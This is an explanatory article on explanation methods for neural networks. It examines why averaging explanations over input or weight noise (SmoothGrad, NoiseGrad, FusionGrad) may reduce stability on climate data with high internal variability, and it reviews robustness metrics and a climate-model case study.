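# Why averaging explanations over random perturbations can make them less stable on highly variable data

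## What averaged explanations are and what internal variability means

SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad explain single decisions of a neural network. They add random noise to the network's input or to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), compute an explanation, repeat this many times and average the results. Averaging should make the explanation steadier, and it did in the inventors' tests on images, but it may not on climate data. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) ranked NoiseGrad and FusionGrad last for stability on one type of network and attributed this to the variability of the data. Their revised 2024 version no longer includes that ranking.

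### Explanation maps and the gradient

A trained network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score, for instance for the class "2060s". The $d$ features of the input might be the pixels of a photograph or the grid points of a temperature map. An explanation map gives each feature a number for how much it matters to the score for this one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveyed the methods that produce such maps and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method fixes something such as a point of comparison or a distribution of perturbations, and readers can learn little from its numbers without knowing that choice.

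The simplest map is the gradient explanation, the list of derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each derivative is the change in the score per unit change in feature $i$, for a tiny change with the other features held fixed.

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a simple example of the difference between a model's sensitivity to a feature and that feature's contribution to the output. Let $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ and take the input $(1, -1)$, so the output is 2. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so raising the first feature raises the output and raising the second lowers it. This is sensitivity, or how the output would respond if the features changed. Contribution is what each feature adds to the output at its present value. The first feature contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$ and the second contributes $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, so each supplies half of the output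 even though the second has a negative gradient.

### Contribution methods

Contribution methods estimate the added amount. The most direct is input times gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, which gives $(1, 1)$ in the example. For any linear model with weights $a_i$, it gives $a_i x_i$, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several other contribution methods give the same result for linear models. Contributions also have different units from gradients. If the input is in degrees, a gradient map is in score per degree, while a contribution map is in score.

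Real networks are not linear, so input times gradient only approximates each feature's contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the first-order expansion $f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which implicitly compares the input with one of all zeros. Climate researchers usually standardise their data (subtract each grid point's mean and divide by its standard deviation), so zero means "average temperature". A grid point at its average then gets a contribution of zero, however sensitive the network is to it. That is sometimes reasonable, but it can also be plainly wrong. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the example of a sum of cosines at the all-zero input, where every feature adds $\cos(0) = 1$ but input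 times gradient credits each with 0.

Integrated Gradients makes the point of comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ before multiplying by the distance travelled:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, shows why one might want to average gradients this way, using a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the function rises between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the input is $x = 2$. The gradient there is 0, so input times gradient is also 0, even though the variable is responsible for the whole rise. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 averages a slope of 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, then multiplies by 2 to get 1.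 In general, its contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is also a contribution method. It distributes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, and one variant keeps only the positive contributions.

To compare the two families in practice, Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, and compared the maps at 500 states. With signs included, the correlation between the gradient and the group around input times gradient was about zero (between −0.08 and 0.02). This is one toy system, but it is a reason for caution about any ranking of explanation methods, because a gradient map that is less stable than a contribution map is also measuring something different.

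### Averaging over draws

Write $E(x, W)$ for the map that some base method, here usually the gradient explanation, produces for input $x$ and network weights $W$. SmoothGrad is then

$$E_{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + \xi_i,\, W), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

To compute an averaged explanation, we first draw a separate random number for each feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. We add these numbers to the input and compute the map for the altered input. We do this $N$ times, with new random numbers each time, and average the $N$ maps feature by feature. Each repetition is a draw, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. For example, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used a noise level of 10% of the pixel range and 50 draws.

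NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and disturbs the network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, defined it as

$$E_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} E(x,\, W \cdot \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

Every weight gets its own random multiplier close to 1. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about two thirds of the weights change by less than 10%. Large weights change more in absolute terms than small ones, and a weight of exactly zero does not change. In the two-feature example, a draw of $(1.2, 0.9)$ turns the model into $1.2x_1 - 0.9x_2$, with gradient $(1.2, -0.9)$. Because the multipliers have a mean of 1, the gradients from repeated draws scatter around the original $(1, -1)$. Bykov and colleagues think of the perturbed networks as an easily computed stand-in for the many slightly different networks that would have fitted the training data about as well.

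FusionGrad does both at once:

$$E_{FG}(x) = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} E(x + \xi_i,\, W \cdot \eta_j)$$

Ten input draws and ten weight draws make 100 maps to compute and average. (Implementations differ in small ways. Bommer and colleagues, for example, include the undisturbed network in the NoiseGrad average.)

SmoothGrad doesn't change the gradient explanation of the two-feature model. The model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and every noisy copy of the input gives $(1, -1)$, as does the average. SmoothGrad changes the explanation of a real network only because the network's gradient varies with the input.

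### Why averaging should help

The gradient often changes sharply from place to place. *SmoothGrad* (2017) starts from the observation that the derivatives of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. For example, the slope of a function of one variable might alternate between 3 and −1 in steps a hundredth of a unit wide. The function climbs at an overall rate of 1, but its gradient at any given point is either 3 or −1, and neither number describes the overall trend well. If we average the slope over many random draws around a point with $\sigma = 0.1$, the draws cover a few dozen steps and the excess and shortfall cancel. The result is close to 1 both at that point and at its neighbours, so averaging makes this explanation both more informative and more stable.

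*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives theoretical support for the picture of jagged gradients. Most of these networks consist of rectifier neurons, which pass on a positive signal and block a negative one, so the gradient at a given input is a sum over the paths through the network that are open for that input. The paper considers pairs of inputs that each switch on half the neurons in a layer and share a quarter. Half the neurons that are on for one input are therefore on for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is open for the first input has only a $1/2^L$ chance of being open for the second. The paper proves that the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

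They also plotted the gradient of networks with a single input variable at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient varied, but neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like random noise. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, greatly slowed this loss of similarity with depth.

The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training. The effect also depends on depth, since a network with one or two hidden layers has much less of this jaggedness for an averaging method to cancel.

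Averaging doesn't always make a deep network's explanations clear enough to interpret, either. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a convolutional network (one that scans an image for local patterns) to count atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. Both the gradient maps and the SmoothGrad maps were too noisy to interpret. The researchers judged this by eye, on a single weather map, with a network that was right 62% of the time, so it's weak evidence about SmoothGrad in general. It does show that averaging can fail to cancel the noise on highly variable data.

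It isn't settled that SmoothGrad works by cancelling noise. The 2017 paper offered its account as a conjecture. Bykov and colleagues pointed out that the usual noise levels, 10% to 20% of the signal, are large enough to push many inputs across the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer. They suspected that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from that boundary, where the function is steepest, and they designed NoiseGrad to reach the boundary by moving it towards the input instead. On that view, the averaged map summarizes a fairly wide region rather than cleaning up the local gradient. Work on a theoretical framework for why adding noise reduces noise was still under way in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024).

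### Internal variability

Everything so far has treated the input as given. In climate science the input itself is partly a matter of chance.

Internal variability is the variation that a system produces on its own, with no change in outside causes. For example, one winter can be mild and the next harsh even though the sun and greenhouse gases have hardly changed, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences grow. The Lorenz-63 system is a simpler example. Its state circles in one of two lobes, and Higgs and colleagues illustrate how a slight shift makes little difference to a state well inside a lobe but can send a state near the middle, where the lobes meet, into the other lobe.

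On the real Earth there is only one history, so nobody can directly observe how the weather might otherwise have gone. A climate model can be started again. Bommer and colleagues used 40 runs of one model, covering 1920 to 2080. All 40 ensemble members have the same external forcing, including the same rise in greenhouse gases; they differ only in the state of the atmosphere at the start. The year 1998 in one member and the year 1998 in another thus have identical outside causes and different temperature maps. For member $m$ in year $t$,

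$$T_{m,t} = F_t + V_{m,t}$$

where $F_t$ is the part that the forcing produces, common to all members, and $V_{m,t}$ is internal variability. Averaging over the members makes the $V$ terms mostly cancel and leaves an estimate of $F_t$. The spread of the members around that average measures the size of $V$.

A network that has to predict the decade of a single map has no such help, so it must find $F$ underneath one particular $V$. Bommer and colleagues built on a study that used this task, *Detecting climate signals using explainable AI with single-forcing large ensembles* (2021), in which Labe and Barnes trained networks to predict the year from a temperature map, using several ensembles with different mixtures of greenhouse gases and aerosols. Labe and Barnes also introduced an uncertainty measure to mask the noise in their explanation maps and extract the robust patterns.

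The difficulty of the task depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the change of interest divided by the standard deviation of the variation that obscures it. If a hypothetical grid point warms by 0.2 °C per decade and internal variability gives its annual temperature a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the ratio from one decade to the next is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, a year picked from the later decade will be colder than one from the earlier decade about 39% of the time. Over five decades, the signal is 1 °C, the ratio is 2, and the probability drops to about 8%.

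A network takes the whole map as input, 13,680 grid points in this case, and can do far better by combining them than any one point allows. But weather comes in large patches where neighbouring points are warm or cold together, so the map provides far fewer than 13,680 independent readings.

### Three things called noise

The word "noise" now covers several quantities, and arguments about averaging on variable data go wrong easily when they slide from one to another.

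Data noise is the $V$ in the equation above. It is already in the input, and rerunning the explanation does not change it.

Method noise is the random perturbation that SmoothGrad applies to the input and NoiseGrad applies to the weights. The user chooses its level, $\sigma$. Using more draws reduces the sampling error, which is the gap between the average and the value that infinitely many draws would give. It does not correct a badly chosen $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ changes that value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes a related distinction between the roughness already in the gradient and the extra noise that SmoothGrad introduces by sampling inputs outside the range of real data.

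Test noise is added by whoever evaluates the explanation. A common way to score robustness is to alter the input slightly, recompute the map and measure how much it changes. The size of the alteration is a third setting, independent of the other two. In the 2024 version of the climate study, SmoothGrad's noise level was a quarter of the dataset's range, while the robustness test used noise of 0.1 on standardised temperatures.

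When someone tests a SmoothGrad map on climate data, the network receives $F + V + \delta + \xi_i$, where $F$ is the forced signal, $V$ is the weather of that year in that ensemble member, $\delta$ is the tester's alteration and $\xi_i$ is the method's own noise. SmoothGrad averages only over $\xi_i$. $V$ is the same in every noisy copy, so it does not cancel as it does in an average over ensemble members. NoiseGrad averages over networks that all receive the same $V$, so it does not cancel there either. $V$ may also have affected the network's weights, if training fitted them partly to the weather of particular members.

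The original argument for averaging is that it cancels the gradient's fluctuations around a fixed input. This does not show whether averaging also stabilizes the map when the data themselves are highly variable.

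## Measuring how stable an explanation is

Robustness tests are based on the idea that an explanation should stay roughly constant around the input it explains. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued for this requirement and found that most popular methods do not meet it. In one of their examples, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the classifier's probability for the correct breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanation changed dramatically.

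The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so we write $E(x, W)$ as $E(x)$. The tester computes $E(x)$, adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and computes $E(x + \delta)$ for the same output class. The tester then finds the length of the difference between the two explanations by squaring the change in each feature's explanation value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The tester repeats this for several perturbations on each of several inputs. Bommer and colleagues used ten perturbations for each of 50 temperature maps.

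### Three formulas

The common robustness metrics all start from that length, and in all of them a lower score means a more stable map. The Local Lipschitz Estimate, which comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides it by the size of the perturbation and keeps the worst case:

$$\text{LLE}(x) = \max_{\delta} \frac{\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Average Sensitivity takes the mean and divides by the size of the input:

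$$\text{AS}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\delta} \frac{\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Max-Sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the largest change within a radius $r$, with no division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert$$

The Local Lipschitz Estimate rates maps as more stable when they change gradually. A sudden jump produces a very high value because the estimate divides the jump by the size of the perturbation, which can be tiny. For the function whose slope alternates between 3 and −1, a perturbation that crosses from one slope to the other changes the gradient by 4. The ratio is 4,000 if the perturbation is 0.001 and 40 if it is 0.1, while Max-Sensitivity is 4 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues preferred Max-Sensitivity partly because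 the Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded for gradients of rectifier networks, while Max-Sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's values do. Average Sensitivity rates maps as more stable when typical perturbations change them little, even if a few perturbations change them a lot.

A climate map on a 144 × 95 grid has 13,680 cells. After standardisation, a typical cell value has a magnitude of about 1, so the input has length about $\sqrt{13{,}680} \approx 117$. Test noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cell has length about 11.7. Suppose the explanation map moves by 2.34 under each perturbation.

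| Metric | Combines perturbations by | Divides by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | maximum | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Average Sensitivity | mean | 117 | 0.02 |
| Max-Sensitivity | maximum | nothing | 2.34 |

The tenfold gap between the first two scores has nothing to do with the explanation. We also can't tell from the length 2.34 how the map changed, because a change of 0.02 in every cell produces the same length as a change of 1 in five or six cells. A reader would overlook the first change, but might draw a different conclusion after the second if those five or six cells were the map's peaks.

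In so many dimensions, the length of the random noise $\delta$ is also almost constant, varying by only about 0.07 around 11.7 from one perturbation to the next. For a given climate map, the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Average Sensitivity therefore differ only by a nearly fixed factor and in whether they use the maximum or the mean.

### Choices that change the score

**The size of the test noise.** It is hard to define a "slight" change to the input. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added noise to an image and counted how often the classifier still recognised it. Uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 caused errors in about half of the copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 caused errors in 85%. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.04, the classifier got only about 25 copies in 1,000 right, although all of them were numerically close to the original.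 Noise that is harmless for one network can therefore make another misclassify most copies, so a tester should report how often the prediction stayed the same. The shape of the noise also affects its size. Bommer and colleagues list bell-curve noise of 0.1 in their table of settings but describe uniform noise when illustrating the test. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 would have length 6.8 instead of 11.7.

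Without scaling, dividing a method's maps by ten would make it appear ten times as stable. Gradients and contributions also have different units, so their raw changes are not comparable. Bommer and colleagues divide the positive values in each map by the largest positive value, and the negative values by the size of the most negative one. This removes the units, but it also makes every cell depend on the map's extreme values. If a map has a single peak of 1 and 0.5 everywhere else, a perturbation that raises only the peak to 2 changes the raw map by 1. After scaling, the other 13,679 cells drop from 0.5 to 0.25, and the map changes by 29. Scaling can also hide a change, since a perturbation that doubles the whole map leaves the scaled map unchanged.

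The mean and the maximum can rank explanation methods differently. Suppose one method's map moves by 1 under nine perturbations and by 20 under the tenth, while another's moves by 3 every time. The first method is slightly more stable by the mean (2.9 against 3) but far less stable by the maximum (20 against 3). The maximum also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst perturbation with an optimiser that could evaluate up to 200 candidates per input. Ten random perturbations in 13,680 dimensions are very unlikely to come near the worst direction, so the maximum over them is closer to a typical value than to the true maximum.

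**Inputs whose predicted class changes.** If a perturbation changes the predicted class, perhaps the explanation should change too. Kiourti and colleagues object that ordinary robustness scores mix the stability of the explanation method with the stability of the network. They compared well-trained networks with versions that had seen the training data only once or twice. On small colour photographs, a standard sensitivity metric ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the barely trained one. Their alternative compares only inputs that are close to the original and get a similar score for the predicted class, and it ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. It needs a separate image generator for every input. A simpler way to apply the same idea is to score perturbations that preserve the prediction separately from those that change it.

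Whether an explanation should leave out unstable features depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a map used to debug a model should include every unstable artefact that influenced the output, while a map used to learn about the phenomenon behind the data should include only the features that the model uses consistently. A climate researcher looking for the fingerprint of warming wants to learn about the phenomenon, and so may want a map that is more stable than the network.

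**Ranks and skill scores.** Raw scores have no natural scale, so researchers usually convert them. Ranks are easy to read but discard the distances between scores, so 0.200, 0.201 and 0.900 become 1, 2 and 3. Bommer and colleagues' 2024 version instead uses a skill score, $1 - q/q_{\text{rand}}$, where $q$ is the method's score and $q_{\text{rand}}$ is the score of a map of random numbers between 0 and 1. They redraw the random map after every perturbation, which makes it as unstable as possible. A perfectly stable map gets 1 and the random map gets 0.

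On the climate grid, two such random maps differ by a length of about 48. A method whose scaled map moves by 2.34 therefore has a skill of about 0.95 under either of the first two metrics, because the divisors cancel. The zero point depends on the kind of noise used as the reference. Fresh uniform noise between −1 and 1 moves twice as far as the reference, so it would get a skill of −1. Fresh normally distributed noise would get about +0.1, because its largest values among 13,680 cells lie about four standard deviations from the mean, and scaling by them shrinks all the rest. All three kinds of map are pure noise, so a modest difference in skill between two methods can come from how their values are distributed.

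### White noise and different weather

The test noise so far has been white noise, in which every cell gets an independent random number. Real temperature maps don't vary this way. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, warn that noise which never occurs in the data can push inputs outside the range the network was trained on, where its outputs and their explanations are unreliable. For satellite radar images, they suggest speckle, a multiplicative noise that such images always contain.

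Independent noise also cancels over large areas. If a network relies on the average temperature of a 1,000-cell region, white noise of 0.1 per cell shifts that average by only about 0.003. A warm spell that raises the whole region by 0.1 shifts it by 0.1, about 30 times as much. White noise therefore mostly tests how a network responds to fine cell-to-cell detail, and it can miss instability under the broad changes that weather produces.

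A climate ensemble allows a more realistic test, which is to replace one member's map of 1998 with another member's. Only the internal variability $V$ then differs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did something similar in a second version of their estimate, which compares each input with real neighbouring data points instead of artificial ones. They used it for criminal-justice records, whose categorical values cannot be changed by small amounts.

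Adding white noise to the input tests whether the map depends on meaningless detail, while swapping ensemble members tests whether a researcher would have given the same explanation of 1998 if the weather that year had been different. Bommer and colleagues say their case study needs robustness across ensemble members, but they measured robustness to random noise. A high score on the noise test doesn't establish robustness across members.

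A swap is a large perturbation, however. If internal variability accounts for half of the variance in a typical standardised cell, the difference between two members has a length of about 117, which is ten times the length of the white noise and the same as that of the input. To separate the effect of the perturbation's size from that of its shape, a tester could add only a tenth of this difference. The perturbation would then be as long as the white noise but have the spatial pattern of weather.

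A correct map can also change with the input. In the two-feature model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, move the input from $(1, -1)$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$. The output is still 2 and the gradient is still $(1, -1)$, but the contributions given by input times gradient go from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. Both methods give correct maps at both inputs, but only the gradient scores perfectly on a robustness test. So a map that changes when one ensemble member is swapped for another does not prove that the method is defective. It does mean that a single member's map is not a reliable picture of the forced signal.

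### Stable but useless maps

An explanation method can get a perfect robustness score by ignoring the network. A map that assigns 0.5 to every cell for every input never changes, so it scores 0 on all three metrics. Yeh and colleagues make this point about their own metric. A robustness score therefore needs to be reported with at least two other measures.

Faithfulness scores measure whether the features a map marks as important drive the output. For Faithfulness Correlation, the tester replaces a random set of features with neutral or random values, records how much the output drops, and adds up the map's values for those features. The score is the correlation between the drops and the sums over many such sets. ROAD ("remove and debias") replaces the highest-ranked features first and counts how many predictions stay the same. Bommer and colleagues replaced from 1% to 50% of the map. A faster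 fall in the count indicates a more faithful map.

These scores are defined in a way that favours contribution methods. In the two-feature model at $(1, -1)$, setting the second feature to 0 lowers the output by 1. The feature's contribution is also 1, but its gradient is −1, which has the wrong sign. A gradient map measures sensitivity, so a low faithfulness score doesn't make it wrong. The scores also depend on settings such as how many cells are replaced at a time. Bommer and colleagues replaced 40, or 0.3% of the grid. Klotz and colleagues found that in satellite scenes, where the same evidence recurs all over the image, removing a few pixels barely changes the output and the correlation becomes numerically unstable. Neighbouring temperature cells repeat each other's information in a similar way.

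Yeh and colleagues measure the reverse of faithfulness, which they call infidelity. For a perturbation $I$ they compare the change in output that the map predicts with the actual change:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top} E(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

For the two-feature model, the gradient predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The constant map $(0.5, 0.5)$ is perfectly stable, but its infidelity is above 0.

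Randomization scores measure whether the map changes when it should. In the Model Parameter Randomization Test, the tester scrambles the network's weights layer by layer and correlates each new map with the original. In the Random Logit test, the tester keeps the network and explains a different class. Low similarity is good in both. The Random Logit test is hard to pass when the classes are decades, since the 2050s and the 2060s look much alike and their explanations may properly overlap. Fresh random noise passes either test easily and then fails on robustness, so these scores too mean little in isolation. (For the randomization skill score, Bommer and colleagues hold the random reference map fixed, because here the worst possible behaviour is not to change.)

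Keeping or dropping the signs of the values in an explanation map can change which method scores higher. When Yeh and colleagues scrambled the last layer of an image classifier, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad. With absolute values, which many researchers plot, it was 0.57 for the gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad.

### Can averaging lower stability even in theory?

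Yeh and colleagues proved that the Max-Sensitivity of SmoothGrad's averaged map at $x$ is at most the average of the base method's Max-Sensitivity over the surrounding inputs. But the base method may be more stable at $x$ than at those inputs, so the bound doesn't rule out that averaging makes the explanation at $x$ less stable.

The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat shows how this can happen. At $x = 1.3$ the slope is 0, and it remains 0 if the tester moves the input by 0.1 either way, so the gradient has a Max-Sensitivity of 0. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.3 also samples the rising part. Its average slope is 0.16 at 1.3 and 0.25 at 1.2, which gives a Max-Sensitivity of about 0.09. Averaging has made a perfectly stable explanation less stable, without any climate data or unlucky sampling. The theorem covers only the exact average over input noise, so it leaves out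 noise in the weights and the extra variation from fresh random draws each time a tester recomputes the map.

SmoothGrad has had mixed results in practice. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it cut the gradient's Max-Sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, where they multiplied the maps by the input, Max-Sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad second-best for robustness and worst for faithfulness, and the review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey suggest that these findings can be reconciled because faithfulness at the input itself conflicts with faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. For example, at 1.3 on the flat part, the slope is exactly 0, but 0.16 fairly describes the region around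 it.

### Are the metrics reliable?

Researchers test metrics indirectly because they have no known correct explanation to compare against. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a framework for such tests, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Klotz and colleagues used it to test whether the scores from ten metrics stay nearly the same under minor perturbations and change under disruptive ones. On three satellite datasets, the robustness and randomization metrics were more dependable than those for faithfulness, localization (whether the map highlights an expected region) and complexity (whether it concentrates on few features). The two robustness metrics were the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Average Sensitivity, so the result gives some support for using them, though the study's five explanation methods did not include SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad.

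A metric can behave consistently and still disagree with others meant to measure the same property. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) ranked 17 explanation methods on six robustness metrics. On images, Integrated Gradients came first on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, but between 11th and 13th on the other four. Expected Gradients, a related method that averages over many baselines, came first on three metrics of relative stability, but ninth on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and seventh on Max-Sensitivity. A study could therefore have recommended either method, depending on which group of metrics it reported. In a side experiment, Klein and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve robustness or faithfulness.

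The companion scores also have problems. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 metrics on networks that process documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another, but the researchers judged the noisy-baseline version of infidelity unreliable. Yeh and colleagues used that version for the digit results above, so the drop from 4.12 to 1.84 is weaker evidence for SmoothGrad's faithfulness than it first appears.

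For climate maps, agreement between the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Average Sensitivity adds little confidence, because both metrics take the same change in the explanation and, under white noise, divide it by nearly constant lengths. Swapping ensemble members, or using a metric that accounts for the change in the network's output, would be a more independent check.

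## The climate study that raised the problem, and its revision

Bommer and colleagues wanted to help climate researchers choose among explanation methods, so they scored a range of methods on robustness, faithfulness, randomization and two other properties. They did not set out to test averaging, but they tried to account for one set of scores by claiming that internal variability makes averaged explanations less stable.

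### The experiment

The data come from CESM1, a global climate model. For each year from 1920 to 2080, Bommer and colleagues averaged the air temperature two metres above the surface. This gave 161 maps for each of the 40 ensemble members, or 6,440 in all.

They then trained networks to assign each map to one of 20 decades. A network returns a probability for each decade, and the predicted year is the average of the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the network gives 70% to the 2030s and 30% to the 2040s, the predicted year is 0.7 × 2035 + 0.3 × 2045 = 2038.

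The study used two types of network. The fully connected network receives the map as a list of 13,680 numbers, with no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. The convolutional network keeps the grid. It slides a window of 6 × 6 cells across the map, keeps the largest response in each 2 × 2 block, and passes the result to an ordinary layer that chooses the decade. It has only one convolutional layer, so its gradients may not be very jagged to begin with.

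In the preprint, the fully connected network assigned 65% of the test maps to the correct decade, and the convolutional network 70%. In the 2024 version, the networks reached 67% and 71%. The predicted years were typically off by four to five. The networks performed better than these accuracies suggest, because a network that dates a 2029 map to 2031 chooses the wrong decade but misses by only two years.

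Bommer and colleagues computed explanations for maps whose predicted year was within two years of the true year, including maps from the training data. They then scored 50 randomly chosen explanations per method. All three averaging methods used the gradient as their base, so the gradient is the right comparison for them.

### The 2023 scores

The preprint reports robustness on a relative scale. For each temperature map, Bommer and colleagues divided the most stable method's raw score by each method's raw score. The most stable method gets 1, and a method whose explanation changes twice as much gets 0.5. They averaged these values over the 50 maps. They also scored a map of random numbers for comparison.

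These are the results for the fully connected network, where higher is better:

| Method | Average Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only rule | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Input times gradient | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| FusionGrad | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| Random map | 0.052 | 0.035 |

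SmoothGrad's scores differ from the gradient's by 0.01 on Average Sensitivity and 0.02 on the Local Lipschitz Estimate, less than the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. So averaging over noisy inputs neither helped nor hurt, even though SmoothGrad's noise level was half the range of the data.

Only the two methods that disturb the network's weights fell. NoiseGrad's explanation changed more than five times as much as the gradient's, and more than half as much as a map of fresh random numbers. FusionGrad did no better, although its weight noise was half as strong (0.125 against 0.25). The 2023 finding was therefore that averaging over disturbed weights made explanations less stable, not that averaging in general did.

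For the convolutional network, the preprint gives only ranks, based on the Local Lipschitz Estimate. A composite form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses different rules for different layers, ranked first, and the positive-only rule ranked second. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the remaining contribution methods tied for third. The weight-noise methods again ranked lowest, with NoiseGrad fourth and FusionGrad fifth.

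Comparing methods by rank led Bommer and colleagues to some odd advice. They suggested that a researcher who wanted better randomization scores could use NoiseGrad with "only a minor decrease (one rank)" in robustness and faithfulness. For the fully connected network, the gradient did rank third for robustness and NoiseGrad fourth, but the gradient scored 0.45 and NoiseGrad 0.06.

The good randomization scores may partly result from the instability. The Random Logit test explains a different decade and rewards a method if its map changes. FusionGrad scored 0.86 and NoiseGrad 0.38, against 0.022 for the gradient. Bommer and colleagues took this to mean that disturbing the weights smooths the boundaries between classes and brings out the differences between classes. That could be right, but unstable maps also do well on this test, and the robustness scores indicate that these maps were very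 unstable.

### Why the authors blamed internal variability

Bommer and colleagues explained the robustness scores with a chain of reasoning that runs roughly as follows:

1. The climate data have large internal variability, so a network trained on them makes uncertain predictions. In their words, "learning from noisy data results in noisy decisions".
2. Because the predictions are already uncertain, additional noise in the input or the weights changes them more than it otherwise would.
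3. The explanations change along with the predictions, so methods that average over perturbations are more easily disturbed and less robust.
4. Methods that use less of the available evidence have less that can vary. The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions, and this is why it is the most robust.

When comparing the two networks, they also suggested that the added noise might lead a network to assign a map to a different decade. The average would then include explanations for inputs where the network no longer favours the true class, which could average away the evidence for that class.

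The study cited earlier work to support the first step and did not measure the uncertainty of its own networks. This step is also somewhat at odds with the choice of maps, because all the scored explanations are for predictions within two years of the truth, which are presumably among the network's less noisy decisions.

The second step would have been easy to check by counting how often SmoothGrad's noisy inputs and NoiseGrad's perturbed networks changed the predicted decade. The preprint has no such count and says only that the perturbations "possibly" lead to shifts in the predicted class.

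SmoothGrad is a problem for the third step. The argument covers noise in the data as well as noise in the network, and SmoothGrad added a lot of noise to the data. If uncertain predictions make averaged explanations fragile, SmoothGrad should have fallen below the gradient, and it didn't. The argument could still hold if these networks are much more sensitive to weight noise than to input noise. But then that sensitivity would explain most of the result, and it isn't clear what internal variability adds.

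The third step also has a gap in its logic. Even if every disturbed network gives a very different explanation of the same map, the average over infinitely many of them could still be perfectly steady when the input changes slightly, because averaging is supposed to remove this kind of variation. The average can be unstable only if some of the variation survives, which might happen because there were too few draws. SmoothGrad averaged over 150 noisy inputs while NoiseGrad averaged over 20 disturbed networks, so the two methods differed in the number of draws as well as in where the noise was added. FusionGrad computed about 400 maps per explanation, but these also came from only 20 sets of disturbed weights.

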